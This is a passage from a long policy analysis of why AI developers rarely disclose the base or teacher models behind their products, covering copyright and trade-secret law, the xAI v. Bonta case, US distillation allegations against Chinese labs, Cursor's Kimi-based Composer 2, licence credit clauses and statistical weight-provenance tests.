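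Japanese copyright law is lenient, so if copyright were the main reason for silence, Japanese developers should be more open than American ones. The transparency index can't test this because none of its 13 companies is Japanese. Lenient law at home also protects a developer only partly, because anyone in San Francisco or Munich can read what it publishes in Tokyo. Both copyright claims and the facts that a lineage statement might reveal depend on where the copying took place.

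For derivative models, a more important question may be whether a model's weights can be a copy of the works it was trained on. Two European courts gave conflicting answers within a week in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it doesn't store the pictures it learned from. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised.

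M's developer never handled the base model's training data, so under the London approach that data poses little legal risk to it. Under the Munich approach, the developer could be making a new copy of any memorised text whenever it copies the weights. An author who had already identified a book in the base model could then use M's lineage statement to find another company to sue. Publishing even the base model's name is therefore slightly riskier than it first appears, if the model has memorised the work.

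### What competitors could learn

In US law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, the mixture of data it uses, and its methods of cleaning that data are trade secrets. For legal data, the company describes a court's own website as an obvious source and sites such as Justia as less obvious ones. A competitor that learned about a source it was missing could collect the same material.

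The concern that disclosure helps rivals is reasonable for unusual sources, but many sources are common. Most large developers collect web pages, and rivals learn nothing from hearing that another company does too. xAI conceded in its own complaint that many AI companies' datasets will overlap. Competitors also learn from each other's former employees. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly acquiring its secrets this way, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026, finding that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used them (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). xAI has appealed (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026).

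The most valuable secrets are probably about method. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Hattingh (2026) gives the example of a new rule of thumb for filtering data. A developer could say that it filters its data without revealing the rule, or list its datasets without explaining how it divides them between earlier and later stages of training. General facts are harder to protect as trade secrets because a competitor can't do much with them.

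By this standard, developers have a weak case for keeping the base model's name secret, because competitors would learn so little from it. They have a stronger case for withholding the name of a specialist data supplier, because a rival could quickly buy from the same supplier.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI filed its lawsuit on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, against Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The next day it published a short, general disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that California might demand more, and in January 2026 it asked the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued.

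xAI's first claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. The company argues that a trade secret's value lies in keeping others out, and that forced publication therefore destroys the property entirely. If the court disagrees, xAI argues instead that the law interferes too much with the property's value and with the expectations behind the company's investment.

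The leading precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticide data. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that disclosing them could be a taking if the company submitted its data while the law promised confidentiality, but not if it had no such promise to rely on. xAI's expectations when it released each model are therefore important. It released Grok-1 in November 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced in January 2024, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed the bill. The claim looks much stronger for Grok-1 than for the two later models.

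Hattingh doubts both versions of the claim and knows of no case in which the first has succeeded for a trade secret. California already requires companies to disclose the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, so an AI company could have expected a similar rule. But Hattingh concedes that the law's reach back to 2022 is harder to defend as a condition of entering the market, because companies can't withdraw models they have already released.

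On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law. He found xAI's account of its secrets too abstract (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He did accept that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). A company can't easily describe a secret in a public complaint, but courts can accept sensitive evidence under seal, so xAI may be able to supply the missing detail later.

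The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. xAI argues that courts should apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, because the law forces it to speak. Two other tests are less strict. The intermediate test, for commercial speech, requires the state to directly serve a substantial interest by means no more extensive than necessary. The lenient test applies to factual, uncontroversial disclosures that aren't unduly burdensome. Bernal chose the intermediate test. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. He thought a customer might want to know, for example, whether a model had learned from certain medical data, and that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such facts.

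But Bernal also wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point. Evidence might later show that general summaries don't help people to choose, or that the law demands more than it needs to. At least for now, he rejected the company's third claim, that the law is too vague. xAI had complained that it couldn't tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal replied that a precise list of topics follows the phrase.

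xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that California had offered no interest except "consumer curiosity", which even Bernal thought insufficient on its own. Bonta called the disclosures "classic commercial speech" in a reply that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) describes. The two sides' favourite comparisons sum up the dispute quite well. Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, reports that xAI likens its data to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters say it asks only for an ingredient label.

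The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has meanwhile paused the rest of the case, and developers must still comply with the law. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily for xAI, so even a win for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

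The choice of legal test could affect more than the disclosure of training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says a broad ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could threaten safety disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in favour of a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products.

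In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit allowed California to make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the court drew a similar line for AI, a state might be able to make M's developer name its base model but not describe what went into it. The analogy is loose because a base model's sources are facts, while forecasts of climate risk are partly opinion.

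### Making disclosure cheaper

In the worked example, the share of silent developers is always twice the cost of disclosure, so reducing the cost from 0.2 to 0.05 would lower the share from 40% to 10%. Several measures might reduce disclosure costs, and each addresses a different one.

A safe harbour would protect developers from some of the legal consequences of disclosing a model's lineage. US hospitals already have one under a 2005 law. They can report medical errors to patient safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't use those reports as evidence, though they can still obtain the original medical records. A similar rule could prevent claimants from using a lineage statement as evidence while still letting them obtain the developer's training logs.

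The hospital model works best for confidential reports. If M's developer publishes the name of a pirate library, an author knows which records to ask for and doesn't need to show the statement to a jury. Protecting the developer from the use of those records too would come close to forgiving the infringement. Reducing damages for developers who fully disclose a source before anyone sues would be fairer. For the works in the *Bartz* settlement, the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 each would have come to about $360 million instead of $1.5 billion. Authors would receive less per book, but more of them would find out that they had a claim.

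A national safe harbour wouldn't protect a developer's trade secrets or prevent lawsuits abroad. India's proposed royalty scheme would go further on copyright, because a developer that disclosed using a lawfully accessed work would owe royalties instead of facing a lawsuit. Disclosing the use of pirated copies could still lead to one.

Broader public summaries reduce both the copyright and trade-secret risks of disclosure, and developers already publish them. OpenAI's Californian disclosure, as Popular AI describes it, groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that if California accepts such general statements, xAI will struggle to show that compliance destroys its secrets. But almost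 any large developer could publish the same list, so customers can't use it to compare models. Accepting vaguer summaries therefore makes the law easier to defend against the trade-secret claim, but it also makes it harder to show that consumers benefit, which matters for the free-speech claim. Broad categories make sense for data mixtures and quantities, but not for a base model's name and version.

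Confidential filing protects details that competitors could use. Hattingh thinks that disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public's interest. Sokhansanj describes a related "safety valve" in SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, that lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. US courts already handle training data confidentially. In a case that authors brought against OpenAI, a 2024 order let the plaintiffs' lawyers inspect the data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection.

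Filing in confidence doesn't remove every legal obstacle. Perault points to *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment also limits what the government can require companies to tell it privately. However, that case concerned companies' opinions about risks to children, and the source of a dataset is much more clearly a matter of fact. Confidential filing also doesn't help authors find out whether their works were used, unless the regulator answers questions about particular works or passes on evidence of infringement.

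Under *Monsanto*, a government that promises to keep a company's secrets and later publishes them may have to pay compensation. If lawmakers expect to make some fields public later, such as the base model's name or the sources of models no longer on sale, they should therefore put the publication date in the law before anyone files.

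## Why developers are reluctant to name the models they built on

A developer that names a teacher model may be admitting that it broke that model's terms of use. Naming a base model gives up part of the developer's claim to have built the product itself, and can also cause political trouble if the model is foreign. Copyright and trade secrets explain why developers withhold information about data better than why they withhold the names of models, because competitors learn little from a base model's name and an author can rarely sue over the name alone.

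### Breaking the teacher's terms

According to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. Under one exception, OpenAI's business terms have let customers train a classifier on its output if they keep the classifier to themselves. Because the terms restrict competition rather than the training technique, a hospital could train a small model to sort its own referral letters. Model M's developer, however, sells a chatbot. If the closed rival's terms resemble OpenAI's, the developer probably broke them when it trained M on 200,000 of the rival's answers.

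The breach is one of contract, which is a narrower problem than copyright infringement. OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights OpenAI has in the output, and US law generally gives no copyright to text written by a machine alone. The rival's owner would therefore mainly have a claim against whoever agreed to its terms. If M's developer had found the same answers on a public website, it might never have agreed to them. The owner would also have to show how much money it lost because of the breach, which is hard when many models compete for the same customers. The owner could much more easily close the developer's account, and a company that uses the rival's model in its daily work may fear that more than a lawsuit.

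Chinese developers risk US government penalties as well as contract claims. In April 2026 the White House classed covert distillation by adversarial states as a national security threat. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions and be added to the Entity List, which restricts US exports to listed companies, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*. PBS reports that Congress has also been considering a bill against "model extraction attacks". A Chinese developer that named Claude as a teacher model on the EU form could therefore be giving evidence to both the US Treasury and Anthropic's lawyers.

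### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to its scale here, the breach of terms and the copying of proprietary capabilities. They also say that distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement.

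They have in mind a far larger scale than Model M's. Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba alone of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, 144 times the number of answers in M's fine-tuning data.

The agencies list, in unusual detail, 12 American models whose outputs they say DeepSeek trained on and 18 for Moonshot, with approximate dates and the skills each company was after. For example, they allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. But the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no usage logs, sample exchanges or comparisons between the models' answers, so outsiders can't check the allegations.

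Some details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but Anthropic didn't release one of the 12, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until September 2025, after the stated period. Moonshot's list includes one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so learning from it may not have broken any terms.

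These look like careless drafting and don't show that the central charge is false. The agencies also have a decent reason to withhold logs, which could show the accused companies how the Americans detected them. But the public evidence was thin before the advisory and remains so. Shen (2026) reported in July that researchers saw no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, in the South China Morning Post article *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" and declined to say whether distillation was involved.

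The accused companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, ABC News, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's AI to "self-reliance". Two days after the US advisory, Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry had not disputed the details and that, as far as anyone knew, the companies hadn't either.

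The commerce ministry gave a longer reply, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said the charge had no basis in fact or law, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also accused some American companies of abusing their market position by putting unfair terms in their user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions. It did not go through the lists of models either.

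The ministry had taken the same position in July, after the first accusations about Kimi K3. In CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the translators note that it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. The two claims are compatible, but they suggest different things to a company filling in a disclosure form. The company can name its teachers without embarrassment if distillation is normal, but naming an American model would contradict its own government's denial.

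### Why papers name teachers and products don't

Chinese researchers have often named the American models whose output they used anyway. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan named GPT-4o as the source of plans for coordinating AI agents.

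So the practice is real, and at least one of the six accused companies has described it publicly. But these examples are research projects, and they don't show that any company used outputs from American models to train a flagship model. The Shanghai dataset was also thousands of times smaller than what Anthropic alleges against Alibaba. AsiaOne reports that a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

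Several factors likely explain why papers disclose what product announcements omit. If a paper describes its teacher only as "a strong teacher model", the work is hard to replicate and reviewers may reject it. Researchers also gain from naming a famous teacher because their paper is about how much a cheap student can learn from it, whereas a company selling the student would rather not remind customers that a stronger model exists. Researchers also face less legal risk, since a university that trains an experimental model doesn't seriously compete with OpenAI. A company's lawyers probably read its product announcements more closely than its researchers' papers.

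The difference may also look larger than it is, because a review that searches documents for American teacher models finds only the researchers who named them. Two of the three papers date from before 2026, when Washington began threatening sanctions. Researchers may well become less candid now that a method section could be cited in a sanctions case.

DeepSeek's R1 is a rare example of a commercial model whose makers had to answer peer reviewers' questions. After its release in January 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. That September, DeepSeek published a paper on R1 in *Nature*, which also published the company's exchanges with the reviewers. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had been trained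 on web pages, some containing answers written by those models, but said it had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining.

DeepSeek's denial contradicts only part of the advisory, because it concerned OpenAI's models, while the agencies also list versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he couldn't be certain R1 hadn't learned from OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it could work without them. The reviewers could insist on an answer but couldn't inspect the training logs. A specific denial is still worth more than silence, because DeepSeek would lose credibility if somebody later disproved it.

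### Do American developers do the same?

Some developers build on other companies' models and say so. In 2023 Stanford researchers fine-tuned Meta's first Llama model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. They named both models when they announced the result, Alpaca, and ruled out commercial use partly because of OpenAI's terms. The American startup Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early fine-tuning data for Inkling, a model it released in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

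Beijing's claim of "extensive" distillation goes further than these examples, but the extent of the practice in the largest American companies is unknown. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, argues that closed American developers reveal too little about their methods for outsiders to tell whether they distil other companies' models. The 2025 transparency index gives this some support, since both Chinese companies it covered earned the point for disclosing model dependencies and most of the American companies did not.

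Distillation is common practice, but the complaint is that some developers do it in breach of a model's terms. Thinking Machines had no breach to admit when it named Kimi K2.5 as a teacher, because Moonshot's licence lets people use the model very freely. This suggests that developers are fairly willing to name a teacher when its owner permits the training. The commerce ministry objects that the companies with the strongest models write the terms to suit themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic also trained on a great deal of text whose writers never agreed to it, so it is slightly awkward for them to insist that others get permission to train on their models' output. These are reasons to change the terms, but a developer that accepted them is still bound by them.

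### The base model behind Composer 2

Developers sometimes stay silent even when they have permission. Cursor, an American company that makes a popular code editor, announced its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026. In the launch post, Cursor called the model "frontier-level" at coding and credited the model's better test scores to the company's first continued pretraining run. Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, which the post didn't name, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

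Users soon found an identifier referring to Kimi in the data Cursor's service returned, and asked the company to explain. On 20 March Lee Robinson, Cursor's head of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base. In a post reproduced by Dataconomy, he wrote that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model, and that Cursor was following the licence.

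Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post, which Willison (2026) quotes in full, and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then conceded that it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start.

Later that month Cursor gave a proper account in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026). The team compared possible base models on their knowledge of coding, their ability to keep track of a program's state, how well they predicted the text of Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. It then trained the model further on a large, mostly code dataset and used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. This account would satisfy most customers, and it seems to have taken Cursor very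 little effort to write.

Robinson's figure also shows how much of its own work Cursor had done. If a share s of the total compute is the modifier's own, the modification used this much compute relative to the base model:

modification ÷ base = s / (1 − s)

Cursor's share of the total compute behind Composer 2, s, is about 0.75, so Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model had taken. That is far above the EU's threshold for becoming a provider, which is one third of the base model's compute (an s of 0.25). If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, and Kimi K2.5 was already on the EU market, Cursor should have named Kimi in a public summary by launch day. Cursor could reply that a model specialised for coding is not general-purpose. Either way, the AI Office couldn't enforce the rule until August.

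Some of what a model practises in reinforcement learning depends on knowledge it gained earlier, so a quarter of the compute doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the ability. The figure is a reasonable answer to the charge that Cursor merely relabelled somebody else's model, but customers can't use it to work out which flaws Composer 2 inherited.

Nobody has shown why Cursor left out the name, and Sanger may be right that it was an oversight. But the company had a commercial reason to present Composer as its own. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which limits its control over prices. Investors may also value a company that can train a leading model more highly than one that adapts a free one.

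Naming Kimi seems to have done Cursor little damage. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that in April, a few weeks after the episode, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May, and *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reported that day that it used the same Kimi base and that 85% of the compute was Cursor's own. Although Cursor had become open about the base model, it didn't disclose which model had generated Composer 2.5's synthetic training tasks and may have served as its teacher.

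### Licences that require credit

Open-weight developers can require credit as a condition of using their models. Kimi K2.5 has a standard permissive licence with one extra clause. A commercial product built on the model or a derivative must display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Meta's July 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 applies to small companies too, and governs what they call their models.

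| | Kimi K2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to give credit | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Anyone who distributes the model, a derivative of it, or a product that uses either |
| Required words | "Kimi K2.5" | "Built with Llama" |
| Where they appear | The user interface | A website, user interface, blog post, "about" page or product documentation |
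| Names of derivative models | No rule | Must begin with "Llama" |
| Models trained on its outputs | Not mentioned | Names must begin with "Llama" |

Cursor was well above Moonshot's revenue threshold, having announced in November 2025 that it was earning more than $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month. But its interface said only "Composer 2", according to *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a blog post that argues the clause was written for exactly this situation. Despite the apparent breach, Moonshot called the arrangement authorised. The owner of a licence can agree to different terms with a particular customer, but the details here are private, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot had waived the credit.

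This limits how much attribution clauses can help customers. The clauses protect the upstream developer's reputation, and that developer can waive them for a fee. A bank that runs M has no right to enforce the clause in the licence of M's base model. Even if a developer complies, the bank may not learn what it needs, because "Built with Llama" doesn't identify a version.

Meta's rule that the names of models built on Llama must begin with "Llama" is harder to overlook, because a model's name appears wherever the model is shared. Nvidia follows the rule with models such as Llama-3.1-Nemotron. DeepSeek also disclosed its use of Llama in the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but put its own name first. The rule becomes unworkable if several upstream developers adopt it, because a merged model's name can't begin with both "Llama" and "Kimi".

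Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models' outputs to improve other large language models. Llama 3.1's licence replaced that ban with the naming rule, so developers who trained a model on Llama's outputs could name Llama without admitting a breach, and were required to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic are less likely to offer similar terms because, unlike Meta, which was giving Llama away, they sell access to their best models and could lose customers to a cheap model trained on their outputs.

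### When the upstream model is foreign

Composer 2's base model came from Beijing, at a time when American officials were accusing Chinese developers of theft. There is no evidence that this was why Cursor stayed silent, but naming a Chinese model carries risks for an American company. Customers may worry about hidden behaviour or future sanctions, even if nothing is wrong with the weights. Either government could also cut off new versions. Washington has threatened Moonshot and others with sanctions, and in July 2026 Beijing issued guidance requiring export licences for model weights that leave China. Cursor could keep running the weights it had, but might not get the next version.

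Naming a base model can also draw a developer into disputes about that model. In January 2026 users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes this as a sign that the model had learned from Anthropic's data. This is weak evidence because the web is full of conversations with Claude, but Anthropic has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distillation. Cursor depends on Anthropic's models, so by naming Kimi it told one of its main suppliers that its new product was built on a model the supplier believes was copied from its own.

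Many American companies evidently think the benefits outweigh these risks. DoorDash's chief technology officer posted about giving "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. China's commerce ministry has pointed out that nearly 200 American startups signed a letter urging their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. A startup that signs such a letter has accepted that people may know what it uses. The risk is probably greatest for companies that sell to banks, governments and the military.

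Chinese developers have a political reason not to name American models. Officials in Beijing present the country's AI as a triumph of self-reliance, and disclosing that a flagship model was trained on outputs from GPT-5 or Claude would undermine that claim.

### What a duty to disclose would change

A legal duty to disclose would do the most to reduce the embarrassment of using somebody else's base model. If all of Cursor's competitors had to name theirs, customers would soon learn that adapting an existing model is normal, and a company could compete on what it had added. Few developers would stop adapting existing models, because starting from a good one saves a lot of money. Some might train from scratch just so they can say they did. Cursor has begun training from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, though it has better reasons than prestige.

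The EU's disclosure duty exempts the companies with the most to hide. Among companies that modify an existing model, it covers only those that use more compute than a set threshold. These companies have the best claim to authorship, so they have the least to lose by naming the base model. A company that uses 1% of the base model's training compute and puts its own brand on the result falls below the threshold.

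Disclosure could increase the political risk, since officials could use lineage statements to decide whom to sanction. It could also lead an American company that expects trouble over a Chinese base model to choose an American or European one, even if it performs less well. Governments that want to reduce dependence on foreign models might welcome this, but those that want their companies to have the best available tools should not. Naming the exact version of the base model helps a little, because a careful customer can then check it for known flaws instead of judging it by where it was made.

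The duty is least likely to work on teachers used in breach of their terms. Suppose a developer would lose an amount L if the teacher's owner learned of the distillation. If the developer stays silent, the chance of discovery is p. A disclosure law adds a fine F for leaving out the teacher. The developer's expected costs are then:

- admitting: L
- hiding: p × (L + F)

Hiding has a lower expected cost than disclosing whenever p, the chance of discovery, is below L / (L + F), where L is the loss from exposure and F is the fine. With a hypothetical loss of €30 million and a fine of €15 million, the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover below €500 million, hiding costs less unless the chance of discovery exceeds two thirds. If the chance is 10%, the law raises the expected cost of secret distillation from €3 million to €4.5 million. That would deter only developers to whom the teacher's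 answers were worth an amount between those two figures, while those who valued the answers more would carry on and leave the box blank.

Lawmakers could instead make admission cheaper by requiring the teacher's owner to accept a €1 million fee from any developer who disclosed. Hiding would still cost €4.5 million on average, so the developer would do better to name the teacher. But distillation would then cost €1 million instead of the €3 million it cost before there was any law, and more developers would do it. Better detection avoids this problem because it makes hiding less attractive without making distillation cheaper. Confidential disclosure to a regulator helps only if the regulator doesn't pass the name to the owner, who will certainly ask for it.

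Disclosure seems to have played little part in reducing distillation so far. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies' safeguards had become more effective, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023, long before anyone threatened sanctions. The Next Web reports that smaller Chinese companies have since overtaken ByteDance's best models, although its Doubao chatbot still had 345 million monthly users by March 2026, more than twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen. Both accounts rest on unnamed insiders, but they suggest that giving up distillation sets a developer back technically, while leaving a disclosure form blank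 does not.

NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that a model trained on those answers gains less from them. This gives customers a new reason to care which models a developer trained on. If a developer trained its model on 200,000 answers from a rival's model, and the rival had made some of them slightly wrong, the developer's model could pass the errors on to a bank that had never heard of the rival.

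## Testing a lineage claim from the finished model

Developers benefit from hiding a teacher model only if the chance of discovery is low enough. Some discoveries happen by luck, such as when users spotted Kimi's name in the data that Cursor's service returned. Others come from provenance tests, which check a model for statistical traces of another model or of a particular training run.

The tests differ mainly in what the tester needs. Comparing weights requires access to the weights of both models. If the suspect model's weights are secret, a tester can instead query the model and check its responses against a record of the order in which the original model was trained on its data. Tracing a teacher requires answers from the suspect and from every candidate teacher, and some methods also need probabilities or an older version of the suspect. All of these tests can lead to false accusations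 if people interpret the results carelessly.

### Why a similarity of 0.99 can mean nothing

The simplest measure of whether two sets of weights match is cosine similarity. If a and b are lists of weights from the same place in two models, then

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

a · b is the sum of each weight in a multiplied by its counterpart in b, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared weights. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

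Suppose one model has the weights (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and another has (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). Any weight that is above average in one model is below average in the other. Yet their cosine similarity is 2.98/3.02, or about 0.99, because all six numbers are close to 1. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's average before making the same calculation, which gives −1 for these two lists.

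Real models have weights like these in each layer, called LayerNorm weights. They are scale factors that usually start at 1 and stay positive. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compares them in four models. Comparing GLM-4.5-Air with INTELLECT-3, which another company fine-tuned from it, gives about 1.0 for both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation. Comparing GLM-4.5-Air with Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE gives a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.02. Cosine similarity alone would therefore make it look as if Microsoft had copied GLM.

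### Permutation tests

A better test compares the similarity between two models with the similarity expected by chance between unrelated models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this using the order of a network's hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and shuffling them, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's output. Their order comes from the random weights that training started from. If two developers started from separate random weights, there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in the other, whereas units in the same position will still match if one developer started from the other's finished weights.

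The tester measures the similarity of the two models, shuffles one model's units at random, measures again and repeats. The p-value, the probability of a match at least this good between unrelated models, is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the unshuffled comparison, p = (1 + 0)/(1 + 99) = 0.01. This is the lowest p-value that 99 shuffles can give, however close the match. Zhu and colleagues got this value when they compared Llama 2 with its derivative Vicuna 1.5. For Llama 2 and Open LLaMA, which Cisco's rulebook treats as unrelated, they got p = 0.26.

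A p-value of 0.01 is too weak for screening many models. The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. Of these, 141 were unrelated, and a threshold of 0.01 would make one or two of them look related by chance. The researchers therefore also used a faster method that pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the pairing follows the original order. This method gives far stronger evidence because it compares thousands of units in each of 32 layers. All 69 related pairs had p-values so small that the computer rounded them to its minimum, about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

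The match survives a lot of further training. One of the related models, Llemma, underwent continued pretraining equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training, close to the 40% that M's developer added to its base model. The test should therefore easily identify M's base model if someone has M's weights.

A developer can easily defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units before release. Zhu and colleagues have a second version that resists this. It pairs up the units twice, using two parts of each layer that must be shuffled together for the model to keep working, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still detected the link to Llama 2 after they replaced any one of Vicuna's 32 blocks of hidden units with a block trained from scratch. It also works on single components and on models with different architectures. For example, it showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B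 Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It could therefore identify M's image encoder.

The second version has no guaranteed error rate, although its results for the 141 unrelated pairs looked like proper p-values. In another check, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random weights. The result fell steadily from 0.81 to 0.03 over the first 18 billion tokens. The drop could easily be chance, but somebody should repeat the check with a longer run before a court relies on the test.

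The test does not cover distillation. A student model that starts from its own random weights counts as independent of its teacher, even if it was trained entirely on the teacher's answers.

### Which model came first

Comparing two models' weights can show that they are related, but usually not which came from the other. Two models can also match because both descend from a third. A developer accused of copying might reply that the accuser copied its model, or that both developers had downloaded the same base model.

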